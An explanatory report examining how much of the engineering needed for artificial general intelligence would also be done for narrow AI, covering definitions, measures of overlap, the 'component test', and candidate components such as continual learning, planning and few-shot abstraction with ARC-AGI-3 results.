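# How far the work needed for artificial general intelligence overlaps with narrow AI work

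## What is being asked, and what do "narrow AI" and "AGI" mean here?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a proposed kind of artificial intelligence (AI) that could do, or learn to do, most cognitive tasks people can. Engineers build a narrow AI system for one task or limited domain, and must redesign or retrain it before it can do anything else. For most of the field's history, every AI system in practical use was narrow. In the 2020s, companies began to sell models that handle many kinds of task, and some of these companies, including OpenAI, name AGI as their goal.

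This report asks how much of the work needed for AGI people would do for narrow AI anyway. If they would do nearly all of it, AGI could arrive largely as a by-product of ordinary commercial engineering, and a government would struggle to hold back one without the other. If they would do very little of it, AGI is a separate project that outsiders could forecast and perhaps restrict on its own. People who agree on all the relevant facts can still give opposite answers, because "AGI", "narrow" and "overlap" each have several meanings.

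A bank's fraud detector is an example of narrow AI. It scores card payments, and engineers who wanted it to read X-rays would have to start again with new data. AGI has no agreed example, so the nearest comparison is a person, such as a new office worker who can draft a contract, plan a colleague's travel and learn unfamiliar accounting software within a week. A machine that could do all of that and most other mental work would be AGI. A general-purpose model is one trained model that serves many tasks, such as the model behind ChatGPT, whether or not it counts as AGI. A component is a method, algorithm, capability or piece of infrastructure that people can describe and develop separately from the whole system. Speech recognition, for example, can be used in a phone's dictation feature, a call centre or a household robot.

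Other definitions of AGI are in use, and some settle the question of overlap before any evidence is considered. The international standard *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (ISO/IEC, 2022) defines AGI as a system that handles a broad range of tasks satisfactorily, which ChatGPT arguably does already. A note in the standard records a stronger usage, in which AGI must perform every task that a human can. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) collects competing definitions, including OpenAI's: "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". It also cites press reports that OpenAI and Microsoft agreed to tie AGI to systems able to generate at least $100 billion in profits, which makes AGI a commercial product by definition.

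### Where the two labels came from

The founders of the field wanted to build general intelligence. *Why We Don't Have AGI Yet* (2023) traces the name "artificial intelligence" to John McCarthy in 1955 and to the hope of machines that would think, learn and reason as people do. Several ambitious projects pursued that hope and failed. Wang's online introduction, *Artificial General Intelligence* (2007, last updated February 2026), says that most researchers turned to domain-specific problems and special-purpose solutions during the 1970s and 1980s, partly because they had recognised how hard the general problem was. They continued to call their work artificial intelligence.

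Calls for general-purpose systems returned between about 2004 and 2007. A few researchers outside the mainstream already had a name for such systems. According to *Why We Don't Have AGI Yet*, Ben Goertzel, Shane Legg and Peter Voss chose "artificial general intelligence" in 2002 as the title for a book of research papers. Goertzel (2023), in *Generative AI vs. AGI*, adds that they learned only later that the physicist Mark Gubrud had used the phrase in a 1997 article. Goertzel dates the book to 2005 and Wang to 2006. About 40 researchers attended a workshop in 2006. Mainstream AI researchers did not share their view that intelligence needed to be studied as a whole, so they founded their own conference series, which Wang dates from 2008, and a journal in 2009.

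*Embodied Intelligence* (2025) credits the term "narrow AI" to the futurist Ray Kurzweil in 2005, while Goertzel points to his own group's book. In both accounts, the term came from people who wanted a contrast with general intelligence. They based the contrast on an argument about how the parts of a mind work together, but the existence of two names isn't evidence that the two kinds of work have little in common.

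### Four senses of overlap

People who say that AGI and narrow AI overlap may mean that both use the same components. AlphaGo, the program with which the company DeepMind beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, shows that systems can share components without being alike. A Stanford panel explained in AI100's *What are the prospects for more general artificial intelligence?* (2021) that AlphaGo combined deep learning from labelled examples, reinforcement learning (in which a program learns from reward signals) and a search through possible lines of play. DeepMind's later versions relied far less on human games and on knowledge specific to Go. Although the method was general, each trained program still had strategies only for its own game. Someone who compares methods will therefore find overlap that someone who compares finished systems will not.

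AGI work is also used in narrow AI. *The General Theory of General Intelligence* (2021) describes systems that developers used both for AGI experiments and to support practical narrow applications. Neural networks, heuristic search and logical reasoning appear in both mainstream AI and AGI projects, but Wang thinks a general-purpose system needs very different design decisions in the details. Two projects that use "the same component" may therefore share working code or only a textbook idea, and shared code saves an AGI project much more effort.

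Overlap can also mean that both kinds of work draw on the same inputs: chips, data, staff and money. The same data centre can train a protein-folding model and later a chatbot, even if the two share no code. Any number of teams can use a component such as a published algorithm at once, but using these inputs leaves less for others. The two kinds of work can therefore compete for them, as when an engineer spends the year on fraud detection instead of AGI.

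A company may even sell the same system that it is developing towards AGI. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 with praise from Harvey, a legal software company, for its handling of legal documents. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* recounts that, at the launch, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman suggested that people might one day date the creation of AGI to this model. Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker NVIDIA, said outright that AGI had arrived. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) observes that neither man specified a definition or a test, and that no generally accepted test exists. Brockman and Huang may well be wrong about Astra, but the overlap in this sense would remain, because OpenAI is selling the same model that it presents as a step into the "AGI era".

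The remaining sense of overlap is causal, meaning that progress in narrow AI brings about progress towards AGI. This can happen without any shared component, as when profits from a narrow product pay for unrelated AGI research. Conversely, an AGI laboratory may use a component that narrow AI also uses without having benefited from the narrow work, because its own staff would have built the component in the same year anyway. The effect may even be negative. *Why We Don't Have AGI Yet* argues that the turn to narrow problems harmed progress towards AGI, because researchers used their own ingenuity to solve each problem and neglected to build systems that could adapt and act for themselves.

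### Coverage and relevance

Even if overlap means shared components, it can be measured in at least two ways. Coverage is the share of the work needed for AGI that narrow AI work also does or could do. Relevance is the share of narrow AI work that also advances AGI. These percentages have different denominators, so they need not be close.

Suppose that AGI needs ten components, which take 100 units of work in total. Narrow AI also uses nine of them, which together take 40 units. The tenth has no use in narrow AI and takes the other 60. The narrow AI field does 1,000 units of work, of which 40 are on the nine shared components and 960 are on everything else, such as fitting products to particular customers.

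| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage by number of components | 9 of 10 | 90% |
| Coverage by cost | 40 of 100 units | 40% |
| Relevance | 40 of 1,000 units | 4% |

The same table supports different answers about how far AGI and narrow AI overlap, depending on what we measure. The overlap is almost complete if we count parts, since narrow AI supplies nine out of ten of the parts AGI needs. But it is trivial as a share of narrow AI spending, because 96% of that money buys nothing AGI needs. Someone funding an AGI project may find neither figure relevant, because they still have to find 60 of the 100 units the project needs, and no narrow AI business will provide them.

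The component test is a challenge to name a component that AGI requires and that no useful narrow system could use. It concerns the count in the first row. If the challenger named one such component, such as the tenth here, narrow AI work would still cover 90% of the components by number, and the challenger would still have to show how much work the exception requires.

The example also assumes that a component built for a narrow product fits into AGI without further work. If Wang is right about design decisions, some of the 40 units will have to be spent again. If refitting takes 10 units, coverage by cost drops from 40% to 30%, while the count stays at nine out of ten. Nobody can put real figures in the table, because there is no agreed list of the components AGI needs, let alone their prices. But the invented figures show that a claim about "overlap" means little until its author says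 which of these ratios is meant.

### Where language models belong

Large language models are neural networks that learn to predict the next word across an enormous body of text. They are hard to classify as either narrow AI or AGI. The Stanford panel still described every state-of-the-art application in 2021 as narrow, but it singled out the transformer, the network design behind these models, as a promising tool for building more general systems.

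In 2023, Goertzel still classed language models as narrow AI. He described a narrow system as one that is competent only at a specific set of tasks, cannot generalise to situations very different in kind from those it has met, and cannot interpret a task flexibly in light of the wider world. He proposed the term "closed-scope" for language models because they do so many things that "narrow" sounds wrong. Their range covers tasks exemplified on the Internet and is broader than any single person's, but he argued that it is closed because it depends on what people knew when the developers collected the training text. People, whose intelligence is more open-ended, have added many tasks to the Internet that nobody could do a century ago.

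*AI Narrative Breakdown* (2026) calls "general purpose" a misleading marketing term. A language model will answer a prompt from any field, but the answer is often not useful, and it takes knowledge of the field to tell. This criticism is more about reliability than scope, since a system can have a wide scope and still do much of its work badly.

Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, uses the same distinction to argue for the opposite classification. According to Musser's *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* (September 2026), he treats generality and level of ability as separate dimensions: a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general but barely articulate. He and Peter Norvig of Stanford University had argued in 2023 that AGI was already here, because the models could do things that nobody had directly trained them to do.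 Although next-word prediction is formally a single task, doing it well takes considerable knowledge of the world, and a user can then ask for an open-ended range of things. *On the Measure of a Model* (2025) notes that many others hold a milder view, seeing language models as steps towards AGI or early prototypes of it.

Andrew Ng takes a middle position in *Large Language Models Are General — But Not That General* and supports it by describing how developers improve the models. To get better results in a particular programming language or a niche of healthcare, researchers may have to find or generate data for that domain and clean it. To teach a model to use a web browser, they may build simulated environments where it repeatedly practises a narrow set of tasks. If Ng is right, part of the work of making a general model is narrow work done many times.

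Goertzel was writing about the models of mid-2023, and his claim that they cannot generalise beyond a closed scope is harder to defend now. In the ARC-AGI-3 test, a system must work out the goal in unfamiliar interactive environments without instructions in words. The AGI Society reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% when the testers ran it through their standard software, and 99.9% through software that preserved OpenAI's reasoning state between requests. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, does not regard a near-perfect score as proof of AGI, and the puzzles are closed and predictable in ways the world is not. Goertzel told Musser that Astra only does faster what he could do on his own, and that it lacks a creative spark. He is asking for originality, which is a higher standard than coping with an unfamiliar task.

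The measured overlap depends on whether a system is labelled narrow AI or early AGI, even when the engineering work is the same. Suppose, in the example above, that chatbot makers do the 60 units of work on the tenth component. Classing chatbots as narrow AI raises the two coverage figures from 90% and 40% to 100%, and raises relevance from 4% to about 9% (100 units out of 1,060). Classing them as early AGI leaves all three figures unchanged.

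This report classes large language models as general-purpose models. They are not narrow AI, and their breadth alone does not make them AGI. A chatbot is therefore not narrow AI even when a customer pays for it only to get help with contracts. Brookings' *The myth of the monolith* makes a similar distinction, treating the protein-folding system AlphaFold as narrow and language models as general-purpose.

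## Can one name a component that AGI needs and no useful narrow system could use?

The component test is a short way of defending a longer argument:

1. AGI would consist of components that people can describe and develop separately.
2. Each of those components could serve some useful narrow system.
3. Developers of narrow products can therefore do most of the work that AGI needs.

Nobody can check step 2 one component at a time, because there is no agreed list of what AGI needs. The defender instead asks critics to name an exception and treats their failure as evidence. The claim is that for each component AGI needs, at least one useful narrow system could use it. This can be a different system for each component. A hearing aid could use one and a chess program another, even if no narrow system contained both.

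Step 3 doesn't follow from step 2 unless someone actually does the work, which depends on how strictly one reads "could", and the components make up most of the cost of building AGI. Towards Data Science's *No, you can’t get from Narrow AI to AGI* rejects the conclusion on the grounds that narrow systems use architectures and data representations that are too different to combine. That objection would apply even if a useful narrow system could use each component.

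### Where the premises come from

The test seems to have no standard published statement. Its premises appear most clearly in Brian Tomasik's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering*, an essay begun in 2014. As a student, Tomasik had dismissed AI programs as "just a bunch of hacks". He changed his mind after learning some cognitive science and finding that the brain's algorithms look just as unintelligent up close. It then seemed plausible to him that broad AI could come from a lot of narrow work, plus work on combining the parts.

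Tomasik denies that all the components of general intelligence must be in place before any of it works. He argues that evolution rarely produces a system that is useless until it is complete, so human intelligence probably developed gradually. AI developers could likewise start with partial versions of the components and make them more general over time, using human labour and narrow workarounds to fill the gaps. He expects many of the intermediate steps to be commercially useful. He quotes a forum user called HungryHobo, who thought ordinary programmers would probably already be using any tools that could help a near-human AI write software.

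These remarks only partly support the test. Tomasik was arguing that AI would transform society gradually, against the philosopher Nick Bostrom's case for a sudden leap, which requires only that *many* steps towards AGI be useful. One component without a narrow use would barely weaken his argument, but it would defeat step 2. The comparison with evolution suggests that a partial general system can be useful, but it doesn't show that each component would be useful in a separate product, because the early stages of human intelligence were useful to animals that already had eyes, memory and hunger.

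The economist Robin Hanson's view of intelligence makes step 2 easier to believe. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he says that the key to intelligence is having many tools, none of them fully general, and that most of the value in tools lies in the more specific ones. If he is right, most of AGI's components would be of a kind that already has a specialised use. If intelligence depends instead on a few very general mechanisms, a critic is more likely to find one that no narrow product would use.

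### Three meanings of "could use"

This report distinguishes three senses of "could use". Bare use means only that a narrow system would work with the component inside it. Preferred use means that the builder would choose the component over a simpler, specialised alternative. Funded use means that someone who wants only the narrow product would pay to develop the component to the level AGI needs.

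One candidate is a general long-range planner, a program that takes any goal and a description of the situation and works out a sequence of actions over months or years. A warehouse company has to decide every night which orders its staff will pick first and which lorry will leave from which dock. It could give the planner the orders, the staff rota and the goal of delivering on time, and the planner would return a schedule. A narrow scheduling system could therefore use the planner, if "use" means only that the planner would do the job.

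The company would probably not choose the planner, though. An engineer can write the same problem as constraints, such as one lorry per dock and no shift longer than eight hours, and a standard optimisation program can then search for the schedule with the fewest late deliveries. The program exploits the problem's fixed structure and can often calculate how far its schedule might be from the best possible one. The planner becomes the better choice only if conditions change so often that rewriting the constraints costs more than running it.

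Suppose that conditions do change that often, and the company buys an early version of the planner. Before then, 5% of its orders were late, which cost it $2 million a year. The planner cuts late orders to 1%, so if costs fall in proportion, the remaining delays cost $400,000 a year. The company has no reason to spend more than that each year on further improvements. Once every delivery arrives on time, it has no reason to pay for any more improvements, even if the planner is still far from able to organise a ten-year research programme, so the planner fails on funded use with this customer.

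Another customer might pay for the next improvement. A shipyard plans over years, and a government planning a railway may look decades ahead. Funded use therefore requires a paying customer at every stage from a nightly schedule to AGI, but it needn't be the same customer throughout. The disagreement is over whether there would still be customers for each improvement until the planner is good enough for AGI.

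#### Bare use is a very low standard

A narrow system could use almost any component that AGI needs, if merely including the component counts as using it, because a builder can put an elaborate component into a simple product and ignore most of what it does. Critics can miss how low this standard is. *AGI past and future* says that AGI must form intentions autonomously and that narrow systems don't need to, since a car's navigation system gets its destination from the driver. But a product may be able to use a component it doesn't need, so the example doesn't yet show that no useful narrow system could use this one.

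#### When would a builder prefer the general component?

*The metaphor/myth of general intelligence* gives a numerical example of why a specialised design might be more powerful. It scores an AI on three kinds of intelligence and defines the AI's power as the product of the three scores. If the same effort could produce scores of (10, 10, 10), (20, 20, 5) or (100, 5, 5), the products would be 1,000, 2,000 and 2,500. The most lopsided design would be the most powerful, even though multiplication penalises low scores. This result depends on the three designs taking equal effort. If the effort needed for (100, 5, 5) could instead produce a balanced design of (14, 14, 14), the balanced design would be more powerful, with a product of 2,744.

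Tomasik gives a real example from Atari video games. In 2015, a single DeepMind learning program played dozens of them but performed below human level on *Ms. Pac-Man*. Two years later, Microsoft researchers beat the game by optimising for it alone. This fits the idea that a specialist wins once someone cares enough about one task, although the Microsoft team could also draw on the field's progress since 2015.

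*Practical/economic reasons why companies might not want to build AGI systems* points out that engineers can more easily write tests for software that does a few tasks than for software that should do anything. The difficulty of testing is a stronger objection to buying a complete AGI than to buying one general component, because the warehouse company would only have to test the planner on warehouse schedules.

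Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, including the deep learning pioneer Yann LeCun, argue in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) that the whole field should specialise and that AGI is a flawed concept for describing the future of AI. If developers followed this recommendation, fewer general components would be the preferred choice for narrow systems. But companies may still buy a general component because it is cheaper or already available.

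#### Who would pay for the last stretch?

A component can be useful to every narrow business and still be too expensive for any of them. *Updating Drexler's CAIS model* describes a scenario in which "general intelligence" costs $999 billion to create, after which anyone can adapt it to each further task for $1 billion. Automating a single task this way would cost $1 trillion. If a specialised system cost $3 billion per task, the general route would become cheaper only at 500 tasks, where it would cost $1,499 billion against $1,500 billion. In this example, every narrow product could use the component, but only an investor who meant to serve hundreds of markets would pay for it, and that investor would effectively be funding an AGI project.

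Competition can keep a customer for narrow AI paying for improvements longer than the warehouse example suggests. *Practical/economic reasons why companies might not want to build AGI systems* acknowledges that the best search engine may be 100 times as profitable as the next best. A company in such a market might gain little by raising a model's performance from 96% to 97% but a great deal by raising it from 97% to 98%, so it would have reason to keep improving the model long after its product works. But it would be paying for better search results, which may or may not require the improvements that AGI needs.

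Futurism's *If We Ever Want Artificial General Intelligence* argued that start-ups survive by mastering specific applications, so people who wanted to build AGI would never get the private funding they needed. Investors have since proved that forecast wrong by putting large sums into OpenAI and other companies that name AGI as their goal. The premise about narrow businesses may still be right, since those investors were backing general systems.

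Which meaning of "use" matters depends on the conclusion someone wants to draw. An AGI laboratory that hopes to borrow working parts from industry needs evidence of preferred use, because companies build and maintain the parts they choose. A forecaster who thinks AGI will arrive as a by-product of ordinary commerce needs evidence of funded use. Bare use is the easiest of the three to show, but it supports neither conclusion.

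### How the test can become trivial

Either side can win the argument by redefining its terms. Someone who thinks no such component exists can stretch "narrow" to cover almost any product. McKinsey's *An executive primer on artificial general intelligence* defines narrow AI as the application of AI techniques to a specific and well-defined problem, such as a chatbot that helps customers with their phone bills. Because this definition depends only on the problem, a phone company could now run that chatbot on a general-purpose model and the product would still count as narrow. Every component of the model, however general, would then count as part of a useful narrow system.

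The same difficulty arises with systems whose single task is very broad. In a 2019 report for the University of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Eric Drexler pictured advanced AI as a collection of services, one of which would develop new services, both narrow and broad. A system that can produce a competent program for any new task gives its owner much of what people want from AGI, but someone could still call it narrow because its one job is software development.

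Both sides should agree on a list of narrow products before anyone proposes a component. They can test each product by giving the version on sale a task from an unrelated field, and remove it from the list if it does the task without redesign or retraining. For example, a phone company's chatbot comes off the list if its underlying model can also draft a contract. A hypothetical product may join the list if someone specifies its task and likely buyer in advance. Otherwise, a defender can invent a new product to fit each component that a critic names.

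The list should also carry a date. If companies replace their narrow systems with general-purpose models, fewer narrow products will remain, and a critic will find it easier to name a component that none of them uses, even though AGI will need the same components as before.

Critics can cheat in the other direction by defining "component" so broadly that it covers the whole system. For example, they could count "the ability to learn any cognitive task" as a component, and no system with that ability would be narrow. But that ability is close to the definition of AGI, so the example shows only that AGI is not narrow.

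Less obvious versions of this move are harder to judge. *Is Generality Just a Bag of Capabilities?* proposes a "subtraction test", which is to list every specific capability that people want from AGI, suppose that separate narrow models provide them all, and ask whether anything of value is missing. The essay counts adaptability and transfer learning (the ability to apply what was learned in one field to another) as specific capabilities, but a system with unlimited adaptability could acquire the rest of the list on its own. Adaptability has an obvious narrow use if it means something like adjusting a speech recogniser to a new accent, but the ability to cope with anything at all is AGI itself rather than a component of it.

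A defender can also exploit the word "component" by dividing the system into very small pieces. AGI running on ordinary computers would consist of operations such as adding and comparing numbers, and narrow software uses all of these. That overlap doesn't show how much of AGI's design people will work out for narrow products, just as a shared alphabet doesn't show how much two books have in common.

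A written specification can guard against both problems. Before the search begins, the two sides should state what goes into the component, what comes out and how well it must perform. The specification shouldn't contain a phrase such as "any task". The component should be large enough to be a research or engineering project in its own right, and a team should be able to build and test it without the rest of AGI. For the planner, the two sides might specify the kinds of goal it receives, how far ahead it plans and the share of its plans that succeed. They would also have to choose between bare, preferred and funded use.

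AGI needs a component only if every workable design uses it. One design might contain a separate planning program, while another might learn to plan without one. If both would work, AGI does not need a separate planning program. A critic who names a component should therefore say whether the claim covers every workable design or only the one that a particular laboratory is pursuing.

### What a failed search shows

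Suppose that both sides fix the terms, search for an unshared component and find none. This is some evidence that no such component exists, and Bayes' rule shows how much. Let *p* be the probability, before the search, that AGI needs at least one unshared component. Let *d* be the probability that the search would name one if it existed. Assume for now that the search never names a component wrongly. After a search that finds nothing, the probability that an unshared component exists is

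*p*(1 − *d*) / (1 − *pd*).

If an unshared component has a 50% prior probability of existing, and a search has a 40% chance of detecting one that exists, the probability that one exists and the search misses it is 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3. The probability that none exists and the search finds nothing is 0.5. After a search finds nothing, the probability that an unshared component exists is therefore 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.5), or 37.5%. Someone who was undecided should now lean slightly towards complete overlap by number of components.

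The result changes considerably with the starting figures:

| Prior probability of an unshared component | Search would detect it 10% of the time | 40% of the time | 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 18% | 13% | 2% |
| 50% | 47% | 37.5% | 9% |
| 80% | 78% | 71% | 29% |

Two people can therefore reasonably disagree after the same failed search. Someone who started at 80% and trusts the search only moderately still thinks an unshared component is more likely than not. The quality of the search matters a great deal. If people at a seminar spend a few minutes trying to think of an example and cannot, that search belongs in the 10% column.

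A search can find only components that researchers can already describe. Suppose there is a 50% chance that they can describe an unshared component, if one exists, and an 80% chance that a search would name it if they can. Multiplying the two gives the 40% chance of detection used above. A perfect search would raise the 80% to 100%, but the chance of detection would rise only to 50%, and if the search found nothing, the probability of an unshared component would fall only to 33.3%. Further searching would not lower it more until researchers had new ideas.

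For the same reason, repeated searches add less evidence than they appear to. If a second search were independent of the first and had the same 40% chance of success, a second failure would lower the probability from 37.5% to about 26%. But people who read the same papers tend to think of the same candidates, and if nobody has conceived of the missing component, every search will fail.

AGI may need components that no one has identified yet. Tomasik cites a 2017 article in which Stuart Russell, co-author of a standard AI textbook, said that at least half a dozen major breakthroughs were still to come. Russell was speaking before today's language models existed, and some of those breakthroughs may have happened since. Even so, anyone who ran the component test in 2017 would have had to leave those breakthroughs out.

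Unknown components may also be more likely than known ones to lack a narrow use. Companies pay for research into methods that improve their products, so researchers have had more reason to discover components with a market than those without one. But a method can't have customers before someone describes it, and engineers may find uses for it soon afterward. These considerations don't determine *d*, but together they are a reason not to set it close to 100%.

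The calculation also assumed that critics never name a component wrongly. They might, because nobody can confirm that AGI needs something before AGI exists. Suppose that when no unshared component exists, critics still name one 20% of the time. With the other figures unchanged, finding nothing lowers the probability that one exists from 50% to about 43%, rather than to 37.5%. Naming a component raises it to about 67%, which is well short of proof.

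## Which candidate components have been proposed, and how do they fare?

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) divides AGI into ten components and scores two of OpenAI's models on each. It defines AGI as a system whose mental abilities are as broad and as good as those of a well-educated adult. The components come from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists derived from more than a century of research on ability tests. Each component is worth 10 points, and a system needs all 100 to count as AGI.

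| Component | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

These scores date from October 2025, before GPT-6 Astra came out. Most of the components have an obvious market in narrow AI. For example, dictation software needs auditory processing, and a camera that checks bottles on a production line needs visual processing. Long-term memory storage has a less obvious market, and it is the only component on which both models scored zero. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a system with 90 points but no long-term storage would still have a kind of amnesia.

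The definition demands little in some areas. Planning is worth a single point, which GPT-5 earned. A typical planning problem is to fit stays in three European cities into a 14-day trip. Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately left out physical skills. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) notes that the definition also excludes autonomous agency and does not specify whether a system may wait for a prompt before acting.

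Other lists fill some of these gaps. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a report on a series of reasoning contests, lists exploration, planning, memory, goal acquisition and alignment as capabilities that AI systems still need. Critics of language models often ask for planning at several levels of detail, continual learning, learning from video, and the ability to generalise from little data. They also ask for reliability, but that is a poor candidate for a component that only AGI needs, because every buyer wants it.

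Seven candidates cover most of what these lists contain. The verdicts below use the three strengths from the previous section: whether a narrow system could include the component, whether its builder would choose it, and whether narrow buyers would pay to develop it to the level AGI needs.

### Continual learning and long-term memory

Developers normally train a language model once and then freeze its weights, the numbers that determine how it responds. After that, the model can use new information only while that information is in its context window, the text it can process at one time. Hendrycks and colleagues call the use of long context windows a "capability contortion", in which a strength in working memory compensates for the lack of long-term storage. This takes a lot of computation, and they expect it to fail on tasks that require weeks of accumulated experience.

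A system with continual learning would change as it worked. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that it might use a LoRA adapter, a small set of extra weights attached to a frozen model. If one layer of the model is a grid of 4,000 by 4,000 weights, it contains 16 million numbers. The adapter leaves these weights frozen and adds to them the product of two thin grids, 4,000 by 8 and 8 by 4,000. The thin grids contain only 64,000 numbers, so updating them after each day's work takes comparatively little compute. The harder problems are choosing what to store and preventing new lessons from damaging old abilities.

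Adam Khoja, who co-wrote the definition, thought in 2025 that this was the only gap that ordinary engineering would probably not close. In *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, Khoja and Hiscott (2025) predicted that closing it would take a breakthrough about as large as the first reasoning models of 2024, but smaller than the invention of pretrained transformers. Khoja gave a 50% chance that a company would release a model scoring above 95 by the end of 2028.

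Better record-keeping might make that breakthrough unnecessary. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that a prize-winning paper by Alexis Fox and co-authors let a model write code to search a complete history of what it had seen and done. If such a record works well enough over months, AGI will need long-term memory but not necessarily changing weights. A fair specification should therefore state what the system must retain and for how long, and leave the method open.

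Some narrow products already learn while people use them. Google's phone keyboard, Gboard, learns names and slang that the user often types. An email company can instead retrain its spam filter overnight to recognise new tricks, test it and release it in the morning. This provides much of the benefit of continual learning, and the company's engineers know exactly which version customers are using.

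Many buyers would find unrestricted learning after deployment a nuisance or a danger. In 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that learned from conversations on Twitter, and withdrew it within a day because users had taught it to post abuse. If a hospital's program for reading scans changed every day, last month's safety check would no longer apply to it. If each hospital's copy learned separately, the manufacturer would soon have hundreds of different programs to support. Combining what the copies learned would restore a single version, but one hospital's mistakes could then affect all the others.

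Some narrow businesses need systems that learn faster than overnight. Card thieves can change their methods within hours, and a bank would pay for a fraud detector that caught up in minutes. But the detector would only need to learn quickly about card payments, and being able to learn employment law too would not make it more useful to the bank.

Demand for broader learning comes mainly from people who use general assistants. Khoja and Hiscott quote OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, saying, "People want memory." OpenAI has since built a test of everyday tasks that includes applying context from earlier chats. HeadTopics' *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra scores higher on new everyday task benchmark* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 80% overall, against 49.3% for a model released in December 2025. The test also covers skills such as navigating websites, so the gain doesn't measure memory alone.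 The test does show that OpenAI treats memory as part of a product, but that product is a general-purpose model, so demand for it isn't evidence that narrow AI businesses are paying to use broader learning.

### Long-range planning

A planner has to search through possible sequences of actions, and the number of sequences grows very quickly with their length. With 10 options at each of 20 steps, there are 10²⁰ sequences, far too many to check. Hierarchical planning divides the task into smaller ones. If the 20 steps fall into four independent groups of five, the planner has to check only 4 × 10⁵, or 400,000, sequences. In real tasks the groups are rarely independent, because a choice made in one often limits the options in another. A good planner also has to find useful divisions and revise them when something goes wrong.

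Narrow products often use planning. Google Maps plans a route through thousands of road junctions, and the chess program Stockfish searches many moves ahead. Each can use methods suited to its own problem, which is why the warehouse company in the previous section would usually prefer a specialised scheduler to a general planner.

AGI might not contain one general planner either. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes an experiment in which Astra could write and run code while playing unfamiliar games. In a maze with guards, it wrote one program to find routes, another that added the rules of combat, and then a third that modelled the moving patrols. A general system that works this way uses established narrow planning methods and adds the ability to recognise the problem and write a suitable planner for it.

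Companies will pay for help with longer tasks. OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026 for projects such as building a valuation workbook or drafting an investment memo. It answered 62.5% of the questions correctly on all five attempts in a test with real spreadsheets and reports, according to OpenAI figures in IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). But these customers are buying a general-purpose model too, so their spending doesn't show that a series of narrow buyers, like the shipyard and the railway in the previous section, would pay for a planner good enough for AGI.

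### Abstraction from few examples

Flash Fill, a very narrow feature of Microsoft Excel, relies on abstraction from few examples. When someone types "J. Smith" beside "John Smith", it may offer to shorten every other name in the column. It does this by looking for a short series of text operations that turns "John Smith" into "J. Smith". Both "take the first initial and the surname" and "always write J. Smith" fit the example, so the program needs a way to favour rules that will work on the other rows.

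The ARC-AGI tests measure a broader form of the same ability. François Chollet introduced the first in 2019, using coloured-grid puzzles in which the solver had to infer a rule from a few examples. The program that won a 2020 contest solved about 20% of the private puzzles by searching through combinations of hand-written operations, an approach similar to Flash Fill's.

ARC-AGI-3 replaces the static grids with small games. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the technical paper for the test, describes games played on a 64 by 64 grid in 16 colours, where the player acts by pressing one of a few keys or selecting a cell. The player isn't told the rules or what counts as winning, and has to explore, work out how the game behaves, identify the goal and then reach it. The games avoid words, numbers and cultural symbols, so outside knowledge helps little. The testers tried each game on ten members of the public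 and considered it for inclusion only if at least two of them completed every level without preparation.

The score depends on how many actions the system takes compared with people. If the human baseline for a level is *h* actions and the system takes *a*, the level score is (*h*/*a*)², up to a cap slightly above human level. A system that takes 100 actions where a person takes 10 scores 1%. Later levels carry more weight. In a five-level game, a system that matches people on the first two levels and then gets stuck scores (1 + 2)/15, or 20%.

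The best model at the March launch, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50% in the April edition of the paper. The table compares that with later results, including the two September scores for GPT-6 Astra. One column gives scores with the ARC Prize Foundation's standard harness, the software that passes information between the model and the game, and the other gives scores with a harness that uses the developer's own context management.

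| Model | Month in 2026 | Standard harness | Developer's context management |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.50% | Not reported |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | 38.3%, measured by OpenAI |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | December | 70.3% | 100% |

The December figures come from Faisal, who also reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led on the standard harness with 81.2%.

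#### Did product engineering raise the score?

The standard harness lets a model carry forward notes it chooses to keep. OpenAI's system also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses older material when a session becomes long. Product engineering clearly raised Astra's score, since the model was the same in both tests. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 96.7% on OpenAI's system even with its reasoning effort set to "none", 34 points higher than its best result on the standard harness.

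The higher score isn't necessarily misleading, because OpenAI developed its features for its customers in general, and human players also remember what they were thinking one move earlier. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Chollet considers settings acceptable if their developers did not make them for the test and every customer can use them. A score can mislead when the harness contains hints about the puzzles. The ARC-AGI-3 paper describes a harness that researchers had designed around a few public games, which raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on one game but left it at 0% on another.

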